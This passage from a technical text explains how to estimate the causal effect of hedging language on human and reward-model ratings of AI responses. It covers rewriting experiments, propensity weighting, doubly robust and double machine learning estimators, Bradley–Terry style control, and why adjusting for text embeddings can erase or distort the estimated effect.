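Asking a model for the style directly is even easier. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to respond authoritatively or "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if unfamiliar with the topic. One group of annotators rated overall quality from 1 to 5, another looked for errors, and a third rated how assertive each response was. The uncertain responses received the lowest quality ratings.

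The instruction changed much more than the wording. The share of responses that annotators marked as refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main results, but the remaining uncertain responses tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. Leaving out refusals can also unbalance the comparison, because the prompts that an "unfamiliar" model still answers may be the easier ones. The low ratings are therefore an effect of the whole instruction, and hedging may explain only part of that effect.

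Annotators found more factual errors in the uncertain responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers' own careful check found fewer. Tentative wording apparently made accurate statements look wrong, which is evidence that hedging can affect ratings by changing how correct a response seems. Assertiveness ratings also correlated with quality ratings at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues point out that good responses may simply seem more assertive.

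Giving more specific instructions or rewriting an existing response can keep more of the text fixed, though either may have side effects. Imai and Nakamura combine generated texts with a statistical correction based on the generating model's internal representation.

### Writers, editors and raters

Tierney and colleagues used human editors to test the effect of intellectual humility, which they define as respecting other views, considering counterarguments and admitting uncertainty. Trained writers produced 176 humble and 167 non-humble statements about gun control, climate change or immigration. Other participants edited each statement to reverse its humility while keeping everything else the same, including any typos. A third group of 1,400 people then rated the originals and the edits without knowing which was which.

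The estimate compares versions of the same statement. If Ȳᵢ₁ is the mean rating of the humble versions of statement i and Ȳᵢ₀ the mean rating of its other versions, then over N statements

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \bar{Y}_{i1} - \bar{Y}_{i0} \right)$$

Whatever the versions have in common cancels out, including unmeasured properties. The estimate is unbiased if the edits change only humility and raters receive texts at random. As a check, raters also scored humility from 0 to 100, and the researchers dropped the 6% of edits that had moved it in the wrong direction. That left 6,195 evaluations of 1,682 texts.

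| Rating (1–5) | Effect of humble wording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | −0.57 | 0.06 |
| Informative | −0.17 | 0.07 |
| Persuasive to the rater | −0.16 | 0.07 |
| Persuasive to others | −0.08 | 0.06 |
| Well articulated | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Enjoyable to talk to the author | +0.03 | 0.07 |

This is the best evidence here that tentative wording itself lowers some human ratings. But the two relevant effects are small, and neither would remain significant after a standard Bonferroni correction for testing six outcomes. Humility also includes respect for the other side, which may affect ratings differently from hedges such as "I'm not sure". The example edit that Tierney and colleagues print also changes some content, because the original calls for gun control to pass "immediately" and the humble version says "soon". Raters who want urgent action could prefer the original for its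 policy.

Human editing is expensive because it needs three groups of people and training for two of them. Halving the standard errors would take roughly four times as many evaluations, or about 25,000. The texts read naturally, but they are political opinions written by members of the public, and readers may expect more certainty from an AI system answering a factual question.

### Testing preference annotators directly

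Human annotators, as well as reward models, could rate the rewritten responses and neutral placebos from a RATE-style protocol. In the simplest version, an annotator sees the hedged and unhedged rewrites side by side and picks the better one. However, the hedge stands out when the two texts are nearly identical, and annotators who would normally skim past "probably" may start to judge it.

An experiment closer to real preference data would pair each response with a rival answer from another model, and randomly show the response in its hedged, unhedged or placebo form. The effect of hedging is the change in how often the response beats its rival. This design needs more data. Estimating a preference to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 independent choices in the side-by-side version, but comparing two win rates that precisely takes about 9,600. In both designs it is better to collect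 a few choices on each of many responses than many choices on 30 pairs, and to report results for right and wrong answers separately.

Such an experiment would show how a hedge affects ratings when the rest of the response is fixed. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that in ordinary use people see many cues at once. A hedge may matter less in a long answer with citations, or more after the same system has already made a mistake. The experiment would be closer to ordinary use if it took its prompts and responses from real conversations and included the earlier turns.

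## How is the effect estimated from ratings already collected?

Leaderboards and companies keep large logs of ratings, and an analyst can label the logged responses as hedged or unhedged. But nobody assigned the hedges at random, so a phrase can be correlated with high ratings without causing them. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, gives an example from the question-and-answer site Academia Stack Exchange. Answers posted on Mondays score higher than those posted on Fridays, probably because the site is busier early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of the Monday answers and trained a language model to prefer higher-scoring answers. The model then used "Happy" in 21.2% of its answers, compared with 13.7% for a model trained only to imitate the data.

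Statistical adjustment can remove such distortions if the analyst has measured their causes. The standard estimators all assume ignorability and overlap but differ in what they model. In the formulas below, X stands for the adjustment variables. In the table of 1,000 responses, X is just question difficulty.

### Predicting the missing scores

*Outcome regression* fills in the potential outcomes that the log lacks. The analyst fits one model, μ̂₁(X), to the hedged responses and another, μ̂₀(X), to the unhedged ones. Both models then predict a score for every response, and the estimate is the average difference between the predictions:

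$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\hat{\mu}_1(X_i) - \hat{\mu}_0(X_i)\big]$$

When the predictions are the four group means, this calculation is the same as the earlier adjustment for difficulty and gives 5 − 6 = −1.

A linear regression gets the same answer in one step. The equation

$$\text{score} = 8 - 1 \times \text{hedged} - 4 \times \text{hard}$$

reproduces all four means, and its coefficient on hedging is the effect. Without the term for hard questions, that coefficient would be −3.4.

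If the effect varies with X, a single coefficient may not equal the average effect, so the regression needs extra terms that let the effect vary. *A First Course in Causal Inference* compares the options on data about school meals and children's body mass index (BMI). Children in the meal programme had a BMI 0.53 points higher than other children. Adjusting for family background reduced the difference to 0.06, and letting the effect vary with background changed it to −0.02. With standard errors of about 0.23, neither adjusted figure differs clearly from zero. The book's main criticism of outcome regression is that the result depends on the form of the model, so an analyst can try many forms and report the result they prefer.

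### Reweighting the responses

*Inverse propensity weighting* (IPW) instead uses the recorded scores and corrects the mix of questions by reweighting the responses. The analyst estimates the propensity score ê(X), then weights each response by w = 1/ê(X) if it is hedged and w = 1/(1 − ê(X)) if it is not. A response therefore counts for more if hedging, or not hedging, is unusual for its kind of question.

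| Responses | Number | Weight | Weighted number | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged, easy | 100 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 500 | 7 |
| Hedged, hard | 400 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 500 | 3 |
| Unhedged, easy | 400 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 500 | 8 |
| Unhedged, hard | 100 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 500 | 4 |

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{ipw}} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{\text{hedged}} w_i Y_i - \sum_{\text{unhedged}} w_i Y_i\Big) = 5 - 6 = -1$$

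After weighting, easy questions make up half of each group. An analyst can check this balance for every adjustment variable before looking at any ratings, and if an imbalance remains, the propensity model should be revised. To estimate the ATT, each hedged response gets a weight of 1 and each unhedged one gets a weight of ê/(1 − ê), which is 0.25 for easy questions and 4 for hard ones. The estimate is 3.8 − 4.8 = −1.

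The estimate from the formula above can change when the same constant is added to every score. This is a problem for reward models because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Suppose the propensity model gives 0.25 for easy questions instead of 0.2. The estimate becomes −1.97. Adding 10 points to every score then changes it to −3.3, even though the effect of hedging is the same. The *Hájek estimator* avoids this by dividing each weighted sum by the total of its weights instead of by n. It gives −1.29 with or without the extra 10 points. In the school-meals data, the original formula gave −1.52, while the Hájek estimator gave −0.16, which is much closer to the regression results.

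Propensity scores near 0 or 1 make both versions unstable. If a language model hedges 99% of its answers to one kind of question, each unhedged answer to that kind of question has a weight of 100, and a few odd ratings can determine the estimate. Analysts often drop responses with propensity scores outside a range such as 0.1 to 0.9. That makes the estimate more stable, but the cut-off is arbitrary and the result no longer covers all the responses.

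### Combining the two models

The *doubly robust* estimator starts with the regression estimate and uses the weights to correct its prediction errors:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{dr}} = \hat{\tau}_{\text{reg}} + \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{\text{hedged}} w_i\,\big[Y_i - \hat{\mu}_1(X_i)\big] - \sum_{\text{unhedged}} w_i\,\big[Y_i - \hat{\mu}_0(X_i)\big]\Big)$$

If the predictions are the four group means, the errors average zero within each group, and the estimate is −1 even with the mistaken propensity score of 0.25. If the outcome model instead ignores difficulty and predicts 3.8 for every hedged response and 7.2 for every unhedged one, the regression estimate is −3.4. With the correct weights, the errors average +1.2 for hedged responses and −1.2 for unhedged ones, so the corrected estimate is −3.4 + 1.2 + 1.2 = −1. With both the mistaken propensity score and the outcome model that ignores difficulty,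 the estimate is −1.35.

One correct model is enough because the bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. This product is also small when both models are nearly right. When both are badly wrong, the correction can make the estimate worse. In one of the textbook's simulations of that case, the doubly robust estimate was off by 0.16 on average, while plain regression was off by 0.08.

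*Double machine learning* uses the same formula with flexible models, such as random forests or neural networks, in place of simple regressions. A flexible model can memorise its training data. Its errors on those responses shrink towards zero, and the formula then has almost nothing to correct. *Cross-fitting* prevents this by never using a model on the responses that trained it:

1. Split the responses at random into two halves, keeping all responses to the same prompt together.
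2. Fit the outcome and propensity models on one half.
3. Use those models to compute each term of the formula for the other half.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average over all the responses.

With one adjustment variable that takes only a few values, as in the example, all these estimators give exactly the same number. With many variables, or continuous ones such as length, they can disagree, and a large disagreement suggests that at least one of the models is wrong.

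### From scores to choices

Preference logs usually record which of two responses won. An analyst can handle such data by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \alpha + \beta\,(T_A - T_B) + \gamma^{\top}(X_A - X_B)$$

Here α is the advantage of being shown first, β is the coefficient for hedging, and γ holds the coefficients for other features, such as length, correctness and which model wrote each response. *DSArena* (2026) uses a model of this kind for users' choices between data analyses, with terms for position and report features. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) adds that the judge's background, attention and time limits may also affect the choice.

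Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so a constant penalty for hard questions cancels out. Difficulty still matters if it changes how much a hedge lowers the rating, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that prompt features rarely act as a simple constant. Only pairs with one hedged and one unhedged response directly inform the estimate of β. The other pairs help to estimate γ.

If β is −1, hedging a response multiplies its odds of winning by e⁻¹, or about 0.37, with the other features held fixed. This lowers a 50% chance of winning to 27%, but a 95% chance only to 87%. So β is not the average change in the win rate, and adding features to a logistic model can change β even when there is no confounding.

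Suppose response A is hedged and response B is not. Apart from the hedge, A is 3 points better than B in half the pairs and 3 points worse in the other half. If the model includes quality, β is −1. If the model omits quality, A's win rate is 44.9% instead of 50%, which corresponds to a β of only −0.20, even though quality is unrelated to hedging. The average change in win rate is −5.1 percentage points in both analyses, so it is the better figure to report. A coefficient can therefore grow as the analyst adds controls even if the controls have not removed any confounding.

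The effects of features that nearly always occur together are hard to separate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on pairs in which truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated to different degrees, then tested them on pairs with the opposite correlation. Accuracy fell from 64.5% when the features were uncorrelated in training to 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. If a log contains few hedged right answers and few unhedged wrong ones, estimates of β will be similarly unreliable.

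### What analysts adjust for

The most common use of such regressions is *style control* on leaderboards that rank language models by votes. It aims to find out what people would prefer if all models wrote in the same style, according to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). The leaderboard Arena.ai has used style control by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which adopts the same four features: length, headers, list items and bold text. In *RSI Arena*, the coefficient for length was 0.169 in the first stage of voting, with a 95% interval that included zero, and 0.394 in the second (95% interval 0.242 to 0.559).

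None of those four features measures hedging or correctness. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applies style control to a French leaderboard, warns against treating what remains after adjustment as pure skill. Similarly, the coefficient on a hedging term added to this kind of regression would include the effect of every unmeasured property correlated with hedging, such as factual errors.

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied how citations relate to people's choices between answers to scientific questions. They used 12,249 usable comparisons from the SciArena dataset and 169 from ResearchQA. They fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates an overall coefficient for each feature and can let baselines and coefficients vary between groups, such as subjects or pairs of models. They controlled for more than most studies do,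 including presentation order, length, and how much of each answer's content was missing from the other.

The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead over the other answer on a feature grows by one standard deviation.

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of cited sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
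| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

The figure for the number of citations holds diversity fixed, so it describes citing the same sources more often, not citing more sources. If an analysis included both the number of hedges and their variety, the figure for the number of hedges would need to be read the same way. The figures for length also show how much a coefficient can depend on the dataset. Hou and colleagues suggest that these figures differ because the datasets used different annotators, procedures and response pairs.

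They call all these results correlations, which is right because their controls don't include accuracy. A well-informed answer may draw on more sources but win because it is correct. They also ran an experiment on four language-model judges, in which they corrupted one answer's reference list without changing the answer itself. For example, they changed publication years or shuffled the words in titles. These changes made all four judges less likely to choose that answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. The human annotators never saw the altered lists, so the human results remain correlations.

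A simpler check for hedging is to count hedge words in the preferred and rejected responses before training a reward model. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* does this for synthetic pairs of harmful and sound advice, generated with instructions that set the amount of hedging separately from whether the advice was harmful. Hedging was nearly balanced in both training sets. The medical set had 5.76 hedge words in harmful responses and 5.85 in sound ones, and the financial set had 4.40 and 4.53. The test pairs were less balanced, at 3.40 and 2.63.

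The correlations already mentioned between hedge words and score margins, 0.07 before training on polite responses and 0.26 after it, come from these test pairs. They are a poor guide to the effect of a hedge because they don't adjust for length, which had a correlation of 0.34 with the original model's preferences, and don't show how many points a hedge adds or removes. They may not even have the same sign as the effect. The reward model belongs to the Skywork family, and in Fein and colleagues' tests, Skywork models usually scored wrong answers lower with a hedge. This model could also penalize hedges and still show a weak positive correlation if hedged harmful advice also tends to be milder.

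### What a list of features leaves out

A longer list of controls would help only if the analyst knew what to put on it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence*, developed a way to check whether a list is missing something. Let X be the recorded features of a response, V an embedding of its text, and Y its rating. The hypothesis under test is that the embedding adds nothing to the prediction of the average rating:

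$$E[Y \mid V, X] = E[Y \mid X]$$

The test predicts ratings from the recorded features alone, using cross-fitting, and keeps the prediction errors r. It then links each response to those with the most similar embeddings. If the recorded features are enough, the errors of linked responses should be unrelated. If linked responses tend to have errors in the same direction, the text contains something that the features missed. Apart from its sign, the test statistic is

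$$\frac{\sum r_i r_j}{\sqrt{\sum r_i^2 r_j^2}}$$

with both sums over the linked pairs. When the hypothesis is true, this number behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution, so values beyond about ±2 are evidence against it.

Liu and colleagues applied the test to 3,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, with the language model Mistral-7B as the judge. After adjustment for the lengths of the prompt and responses and for which models wrote the responses, the embeddings still helped to predict the judge's choices (p = 0.0008). The embeddings also helped to predict human quality ratings of 3,400 replies from OpenAssistant, after adjustment for length and the number of ratings (p = 0.002). The evidence that they helped to predict human error labels on 1,000 mathematical solutions fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.068). That test's adjustment included the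 subject and difficulty of the problem, but its sample was also much smaller.

An established rival test found nothing significant in any of the three datasets, possibly because it is less sensitive. In one simulation with 500 observations and a curved relationship, it detected the signal 10.4% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the new test. When Liu and colleagues simulated ratings that depended only on the recorded features of the OpenAssistant and Arena data, the new test wrongly rejected the hypothesis 4.8% to 6.0% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

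The leftover information could concern accuracy, relevance, tone or hedging itself, and the test does not identify which. A small p-value also does not show that the missing information is important or that it is a confounder, since a confounder must also be related to hedging. But the results do show that length and model identity leave out parts of the text that matter to raters, so ignorability is hard to defend when an analyst adjusts only for features like these.

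To adjust for embeddings, the analyst adds the embedding to X and keeps the same formulas. One model predicts the rating from the embedding, and another, the propensity model, predicts whether the response is hedged. The embeddings of individual replies in the OpenAssistant analysis have 384 entries, far too many for a table of group means, so the flexible models and cross-fitting of double machine learning become useful. Causes outside the text, such as the rater's expertise or the day of the week, still need separate variables. Unusually, the propensity model must estimate the chance that a response is hedged from a vector that may already encode the hedge.

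## Why can adjusting for embeddings remove the effect?

Hedging is part of the text, so anyone who has the whole text knows whether a response is hedged. Gui and Veitch start from the fact that, given the full text, the probability of treatment (here, hedging) is always 0 or 1. An embedding holds less information than the text, but the more of the text it preserves to cover every confounder, the more likely it is to reveal the hedge too.

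The problem is a lack of overlap, which can occur even when ignorability holds. *A First Course in Causal Inference* points out that ignorability holds automatically when the adjustment variables determine the treatment. Among responses with identical values of those variables, the treatment never varies, and a constant is independent of everything. Ignorability then doesn't help us estimate the effect, because there are no treated and untreated responses with the same values to compare.

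*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off. A weak embedding leaves out confounders, while a rich one removes the variation in treatment that the comparison needs. In the paper's tests, raw embeddings predicted the treatment almost perfectly. However, the tests compared only the fifths of texts with the most and least of a feature, which made the treatment easier to predict than it would be in a log full of mild hedges.

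*Absorption* occurs when adjustment removes a real treatment effect from the estimate because the adjustment variables encode the treatment. It can happen in more than one way, and the estimate depends on both the embedding and the estimator.

### Adding a hedge flag to the example

In the earlier example of 1,000 responses to easy and hard questions, the true effect of hedging is −1. Suppose the analyst adjusts for difficulty and for a flag that equals 1 when the response contains a hedge and 0 otherwise.

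| Question | Flag | Hedged responses | Unhedged responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 100, mean score 7 | none |
| Easy | 0 | none | 400, mean score 8 |
| Hard | 1 | 400, mean score 3 | none |
| Hard | 0 | none | 100, mean score 4 |

Adjustment requires comparing hedged and unhedged responses within every row, but every row lacks one of the two. The missing scores could be anything. If unhedged responses with a flag of 1 would score 7 on easy questions, the effect in the first row is 0, and if they would score 12, it is −5. More data would not fill the empty cells, because an unhedged response cannot have a flag of 1.

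With the same 1,000 responses, adjusting for difficulty alone gave the correct estimate. The flag is not a confounder, so nobody would adjust for it on purpose, but an analyst who adjusts for an embedding may do so without noticing.

### From prediction error to overlap

Real embeddings may reveal the hedge only approximately. Neubrander and colleagues prove a bound that connects how well a representation predicts the treatment with how much overlap can remain. Let b(W) be the representation of a text W, and let e_b(W) be the propensity score given that representation. Define

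$$R_b = E\big[\min\big(e_b(W),\ 1 - e_b(W)\big)\big]$$

This is the error rate of the best possible classifier that predicts hedging from the representation. If a certain kind of response is hedged 80% of the time, for example, the best guess is "hedged", which is wrong 20% of the time. The theorem states that for any α between 0 and 0.5,

$$P\big(\alpha \le e_b(W) \le 1 - \alpha\big) \le \frac{R_b}{\alpha}$$

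The bound holds because every text with a propensity score between α and 1 − α has an error probability of at least α. These texts therefore contribute at least α times their share to R_b, so their share is at most R_b/α.

If the best classifier is wrong 1% of the time, at most 0.01/0.1 = 10% of the texts have propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9. If it is never wrong, every propensity score is 0 or 1. Neubrander and colleagues call this case exact encoding, and the hedge flag is an example.

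The best possible classifier is unknown, but no classifier can beat it, so the error rate of any classifier on new responses is an upper bound on R_b, apart from sampling error. If a classifier trained on the embeddings has a 1% error rate, overlap is poor. An error rate of 20% is less informative, because a better classifier might make far fewer errors.

A high R_b doesn't guarantee overlap either. Suppose an embedding reveals the treatment exactly for half of the responses and gives no information about the other half, which are hedged with probability 0.5. Then R_b is 0.25 and the bound is 250%, which rules out nothing, yet half of the responses have no overlap.

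A low R_b can also have more than one cause. In the example, difficulty alone gives an error rate of 20%, so an embedding with an error rate of 1% must contain something beyond difficulty, probably the hedge. In real logs, the error rate under the true confounders is unknown. If a language model hedged all its medical answers and nothing else, topic alone would predict hedging perfectly. Overlap would then fail whatever the representation, and we could not use the log to separate the effect of hedging from that of topic. Rare hedging also makes R_b small. When only 1% of responses are hedged, always guessing "unhedged" is wrong 1% of the time, even if the embedding contains nothing about hedges.

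### Many weak clues

The entries of an embedding can predict hedging together even if no single entry does. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, show how strong an assumption overlap becomes with many adjustment variables. Each added variable may capture a confounder that was previously unmeasured, but it also brings the full set closer to predicting the treatment.

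Suppose half of the responses are hedged and an embedding has 384 independent, normally distributed entries. On each entry, the means of hedged and unhedged responses differ by 0.2 standard deviations. The best classifier using a single entry would correctly classify a response as hedged or unhedged only 54% of the time, but the best classifier using all 384 entries would be right 97.5% of the time.

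D'Amour and colleagues turn this argument around and ask what overlap implies about the variables. They assume strict overlap, meaning that every propensity score lies between η and 1 − η for some fixed η. With p adjustment variables and equal numbers of hedged and unhedged responses, the average difference in means between the two groups then satisfies

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\big|\mu_1^{(k)} - \mu_0^{(k)}\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{p}\left(\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)} - 4\right)}$$

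where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the variables' covariance matrix within one of the groups, which is large when the variables are strongly correlated. For uncorrelated variables with a variance of 1, λ is 1. If η is 0.1 and p is 384, the average difference can be at most 0.14 standard deviations, so the differences of 0.2 are already too large. With 4,096 entries the limit falls to 0.04. Correlation loosens the bound, and embedding entries usually are correlated, so these limits are stricter than the ones for a real embedding.

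They also derive the same inequality as Neubrander and colleagues, stated in terms of a classifier's accuracy. They use it to show that if the best classifier becomes perfect as the number of variables grows, the share of the sample that an analyst must trim approaches 100%.

Some loss of overlap comes from estimation alone. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, simulated a treatment that depended on a single hidden confounder, with good overlap. When they estimated propensity scores from many noisy stand-ins for that confounder, more of the scores moved close to 0 or 1 as the number of stand-ins grew. They distinguish this from a true lack of overlap, because the effect is still identifiable and only the estimates are unstable.

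In their main application, which is medical, the text is a patient's clinical notes and the treatment is a doctor's decision, which is not part of the wording. When the treatment is hedging, the embedding can also encode it directly. More data would stabilise the estimates in their simulation, but would not add any comparable pairs to the table with the hedge flag.

### Extreme weights

Suppose now that the flag is wrong for 1% of responses of every kind. There are again a few comparable pairs.

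| Question | Flag | Hedged | Unhedged | Propensity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 99 | 4 | 0.961 |
| Easy | 0 | 1 | 396 | 0.003 |
| Hard | 1 | 396 | 1 | 0.997 |
| Hard | 0 | 4 | 99 | 0.039 |

R_b is 10/1,000 = 0.01, so by the theorem at most 10% of the responses can have propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9, and in this case none do.

Inverse propensity weighting gives the one hedged easy response with a flag of 0 a weight of 397. That response carries 39.7% of the weight in the estimated average for hedged responses. If its score happens to be three points above the typical score, the estimated effect rises from −1 to +0.2.

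The imprecision is not specific to weighting. D'Amour and colleagues give the standard lower limit on the variance of estimators that make no assumptions about the shape of the outcome model. In large samples, the standard error is at least √(V/n), where

$$V = E\left[\frac{\text{Var}(Y(1) \mid X)}{e(X)} + \frac{\text{Var}(Y(0) \mid X)}{1 - e(X)} + \big(\tau(X) - \tau\big)^2\right]$$

Here τ(X) is the average effect among responses with adjustment variables X, and τ is the overall average. Because the propensity score is in the denominator, a few values near 0 or 1 can dominate V. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points within each kind of question. Adjusting for difficulty alone gives a standard error of 0.16. Adding the flag raises it to 1.13, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.2 points on either side of the estimate. Returning to 0.16 would take about 51,000 responses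 instead of 1,000.

Trimming to propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9 would discard all 1,000 responses, and a range of 0.01 to 0.99 would keep 206. The remaining responses are also unusual, because their embeddings don't clearly show whether they are hedged. In a real log these might be borderline cases such as "the evidence suggests". A precise estimate for them would be weak evidence about the effect of clear hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure".

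*Winsorising* keeps every response but moves extreme propensity scores to the nearest limit. With limits of 0.1 and 0.9, all responses with a flag of 1 get a propensity score of 0.9 and all those with a flag of 0 get 0.1, whatever the difficulty of the question. The Hájek estimate is then

$$\frac{120 \times 7 + 480 \times 3}{600} - \frac{480 \times 8 + 120 \times 4}{600} = 3.8 - 7.2 = -3.4$$

which is exactly the raw difference. The weights no longer depend on difficulty, so all the confounding comes back. An embedding that encodes the hedge can therefore make the effect look more than three times as large as it is, instead of making it disappear.

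Something similar happened in simulations that Tierney and colleagues built from their humility experiment. With one language-model method, all 600 runs had at least one estimated propensity score of exactly 0 or 1, so the researchers could not compute the doubly robust estimate without trimming or winsorising the scores. After they did so, the estimates resembled the raw differences. In the run they describe in detail, most propensity scores were already between 0.1 and 0.9, so winsorising may not fully explain that result. They suspect that the representation had also missed the confounders.

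### When the regression shares the effect out

Outcome regression can also produce errors, even though it doesn't use propensity scores. It attributes part of a lower score to the treatment and part to the embedding. If the embedding contains a copy of the treatment, the data can't determine how much to attribute to each.

Suppose a regression already accounts for difficulty, and one entry of the embedding, C, always equals T. Then any coefficients on T and C that sum to −1 fit the scores equally well, such as −1 on T and 0 on C, −0.5 on each, or +5 on T and −6 on C.

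Analysts who use long embeddings usually add a penalty on large coefficients, because an ordinary regression with thousands of variables fits noise. *Ridge regression* penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. Suppose the effect of T is −1 and one embedding variable duplicates T. Putting −1 on T alone gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while putting −0.5 on each gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the regression splits the effect evenly between them.

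With k exact copies, the problem is to minimise

$$\beta^2 + \gamma_1^2 + \dots + \gamma_k^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \beta + \gamma_1 + \dots + \gamma_k = \tau$$

where β is the coefficient on the treatment and the γs are the coefficients on the copies. The sum of squares is smallest when all k + 1 coefficients are equal, so the treatment keeps

$$\beta = \frac{\tau}{k+1}$$

One copy reduces an estimated effect of −1 to −0.5, nine reduce it to −0.1, and 99 reduce it to −0.01. This calculation assumes the copies use the same 0-to-1 scale as the treatment and the penalty is vanishingly small, so that the coefficients still add up to τ. A larger penalty would also shrink their sum.

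The model predicts ratings as well as before, because the coefficients on the copies of T in the embedding make up for what the coefficient on T has lost. Testing the model on new ratings would not reveal the problem. The error appears only when the analyst estimates the effect of changing T while holding the embedding fixed, which is impossible if the embedding contains an exact copy of T.

The scale of the copy matters too. If a single entry equals c times the treatment, with c greater than 1, a smaller coefficient on that entry gives the same prediction, so the penalty shifts more of the effect onto it. The treatment's coefficient becomes τ/(1 + c²). When c = 10, this is about −0.01, roughly the same as with 99 copies on the treatment's scale. Copies can easily end up on a larger scale by accident, because analysts often rescale embedding entries to a standard deviation of 1 but leave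 the treatment as 0 or 1. If half of the responses are hedged, the treatment's standard deviation is 0.5, so a rescaled copy has c = 2 and the treatment's coefficient is only a fifth of τ.

The *lasso* penalises absolute values instead of squares. When the copy has the larger scale, the solution with the smallest penalty puts the whole effect on the copy and gives the treatment a coefficient of exactly zero.

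A real embedding is unlikely to have an entry that equals the hedge label, but a weighted sum of many entries may come close. Ridge regression treats such a sum much as it would treat a single entry that copied the label. Fein and colleagues found a similar hedging direction inside reward models.

One remedy is to exempt the treatment from the penalty. In the example with exact copies, the treatment then keeps the full −1, because the penalty is smallest when the copies' coefficients are zero. But the penalty still shrinks the coefficients of the real confounders. If it shrinks the coefficient for hard questions from −4 to −3, part of the missing point shifts to the treatment coefficient. Hard questions make up 80% of the hedged responses and 20% of the unhedged ones, so the estimated effect becomes −1 − (0.8 − 0.2) × 1 = −1.6.

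Neural networks can fail in the same way. Gui and Veitch warn that a network trained on the treatment and the text may use only the text. It then predicts the same score for T = 1 and T = 0, so the estimated effect is zero. Gui and Veitch avoid this by giving the network separate outputs for hedged and unhedged responses. However, the output for unhedged responses must then predict scores for hedged ones, which it was not trained on, so the estimate depends on how the network extrapolates. Another method, TextCause, repeatedly estimated no effect in simulations where there was one, and Tierney and colleagues suspect that treatment encoding was the cause.

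Double machine learning doesn't solve the problem either. The version that Feldman and colleagues use predicts both the treatment and the score from the embedding, then relates the two sets of prediction errors. If the effect is the same for every response, the estimate is

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{\sum_i \big(T_i - \hat{e}(X_i)\big)\big(Y_i - \hat{m}(X_i)\big)}{\sum_i \big(T_i - \hat{e}(X_i)\big)^2}$$

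where m̂(X) is the score predicted from the embedding alone. With perfect prediction of the treatment, this is zero divided by zero. With nearly perfect prediction, small differences between the two models matter a great deal.

Suppose hedging is the only thing that affects scores and its effect is −1. If the treatment model leaves 10% of the variation in hedging unexplained and the score model leaves only 1% of the hedge's contribution unexplained, the estimate is −1 × 0.01/0.1 = −0.1. If the percentages are swapped, the estimate is −10. Cross-fitting doesn't help, because the embeddings of new responses also encode hedging.

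### When the embedding carries the effect to the score

Embeddings from the reward model itself cause a different problem. In the standard design, the score is a weighted sum of the entries of the model's final vector h, plus a constant:

$$r = w^{\top}h + c$$

Since a hedge can change the score only by changing h, the vector is a mediator, and holding it fixed removes the effect.

Suppose an analyst scores a set of responses and regresses the scores on h and the hedge label:

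$$r = a + \beta^{\top}h + \delta T$$

Setting β = w, a = c and δ = 0 reproduces every score exactly. Could another solution fit as well with a different δ? Subtracting one perfect fit from the other gives

$$\delta T = (w - \beta)^{\top}h + (c - a)$$

If δ were not zero, we could divide by it and write the hedge label as a linear function of h. There are therefore two cases:

- If the label is not a linear function of h, the coefficient on hedging is exactly zero.
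- If the label is a linear function of h, every value of δ fits perfectly and the coefficient is undefined.

The coefficient on hedging would be zero, or undefined, whether adding "I think" lowered the reward model's score by 0.1 points or by 20. This holds as long as the model's final layer is linear, the regression is unpenalised and includes the complete embedding vector, and the scores are not rounded or otherwise transformed afterwards.

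The undefined case is common when there are few responses. If h has 4,096 entries and the log has 1,000 responses, some weighted sum of the entries will almost always reproduce the labels exactly, even if the labels are random. A ridge penalty would then produce a number, but it would depend on how the variables are scaled.

Adjusting for embeddings can remove the effect even when overlap is good. Suppose a reward model's vector has two entries, the quality of the answer and how unsure it sounds, and the score is the first minus the second. Adding a hedge to any answer raises the second entry by one, so the effect on the score is −1. But unhedged answers also vary widely in how unsure they sound, so the vector only weakly predicts whether an answer is hedged. The analyst can therefore find many hedged and unhedged answers with nearly the same vector, and these have nearly the same score because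 the vector determines the score. The result is a precise estimate of zero, which leaves out the effect hedging has by making an answer sound less sure. In this example, that is the entire effect.

More flexible methods give the same result, since they can also predict the score perfectly from h. One word's vector from a middle layer of the reward model doesn't determine the score by itself, because later layers combine it with information from other words. But it may still carry part of the hedge's effect, and adjusting for it would remove that part.

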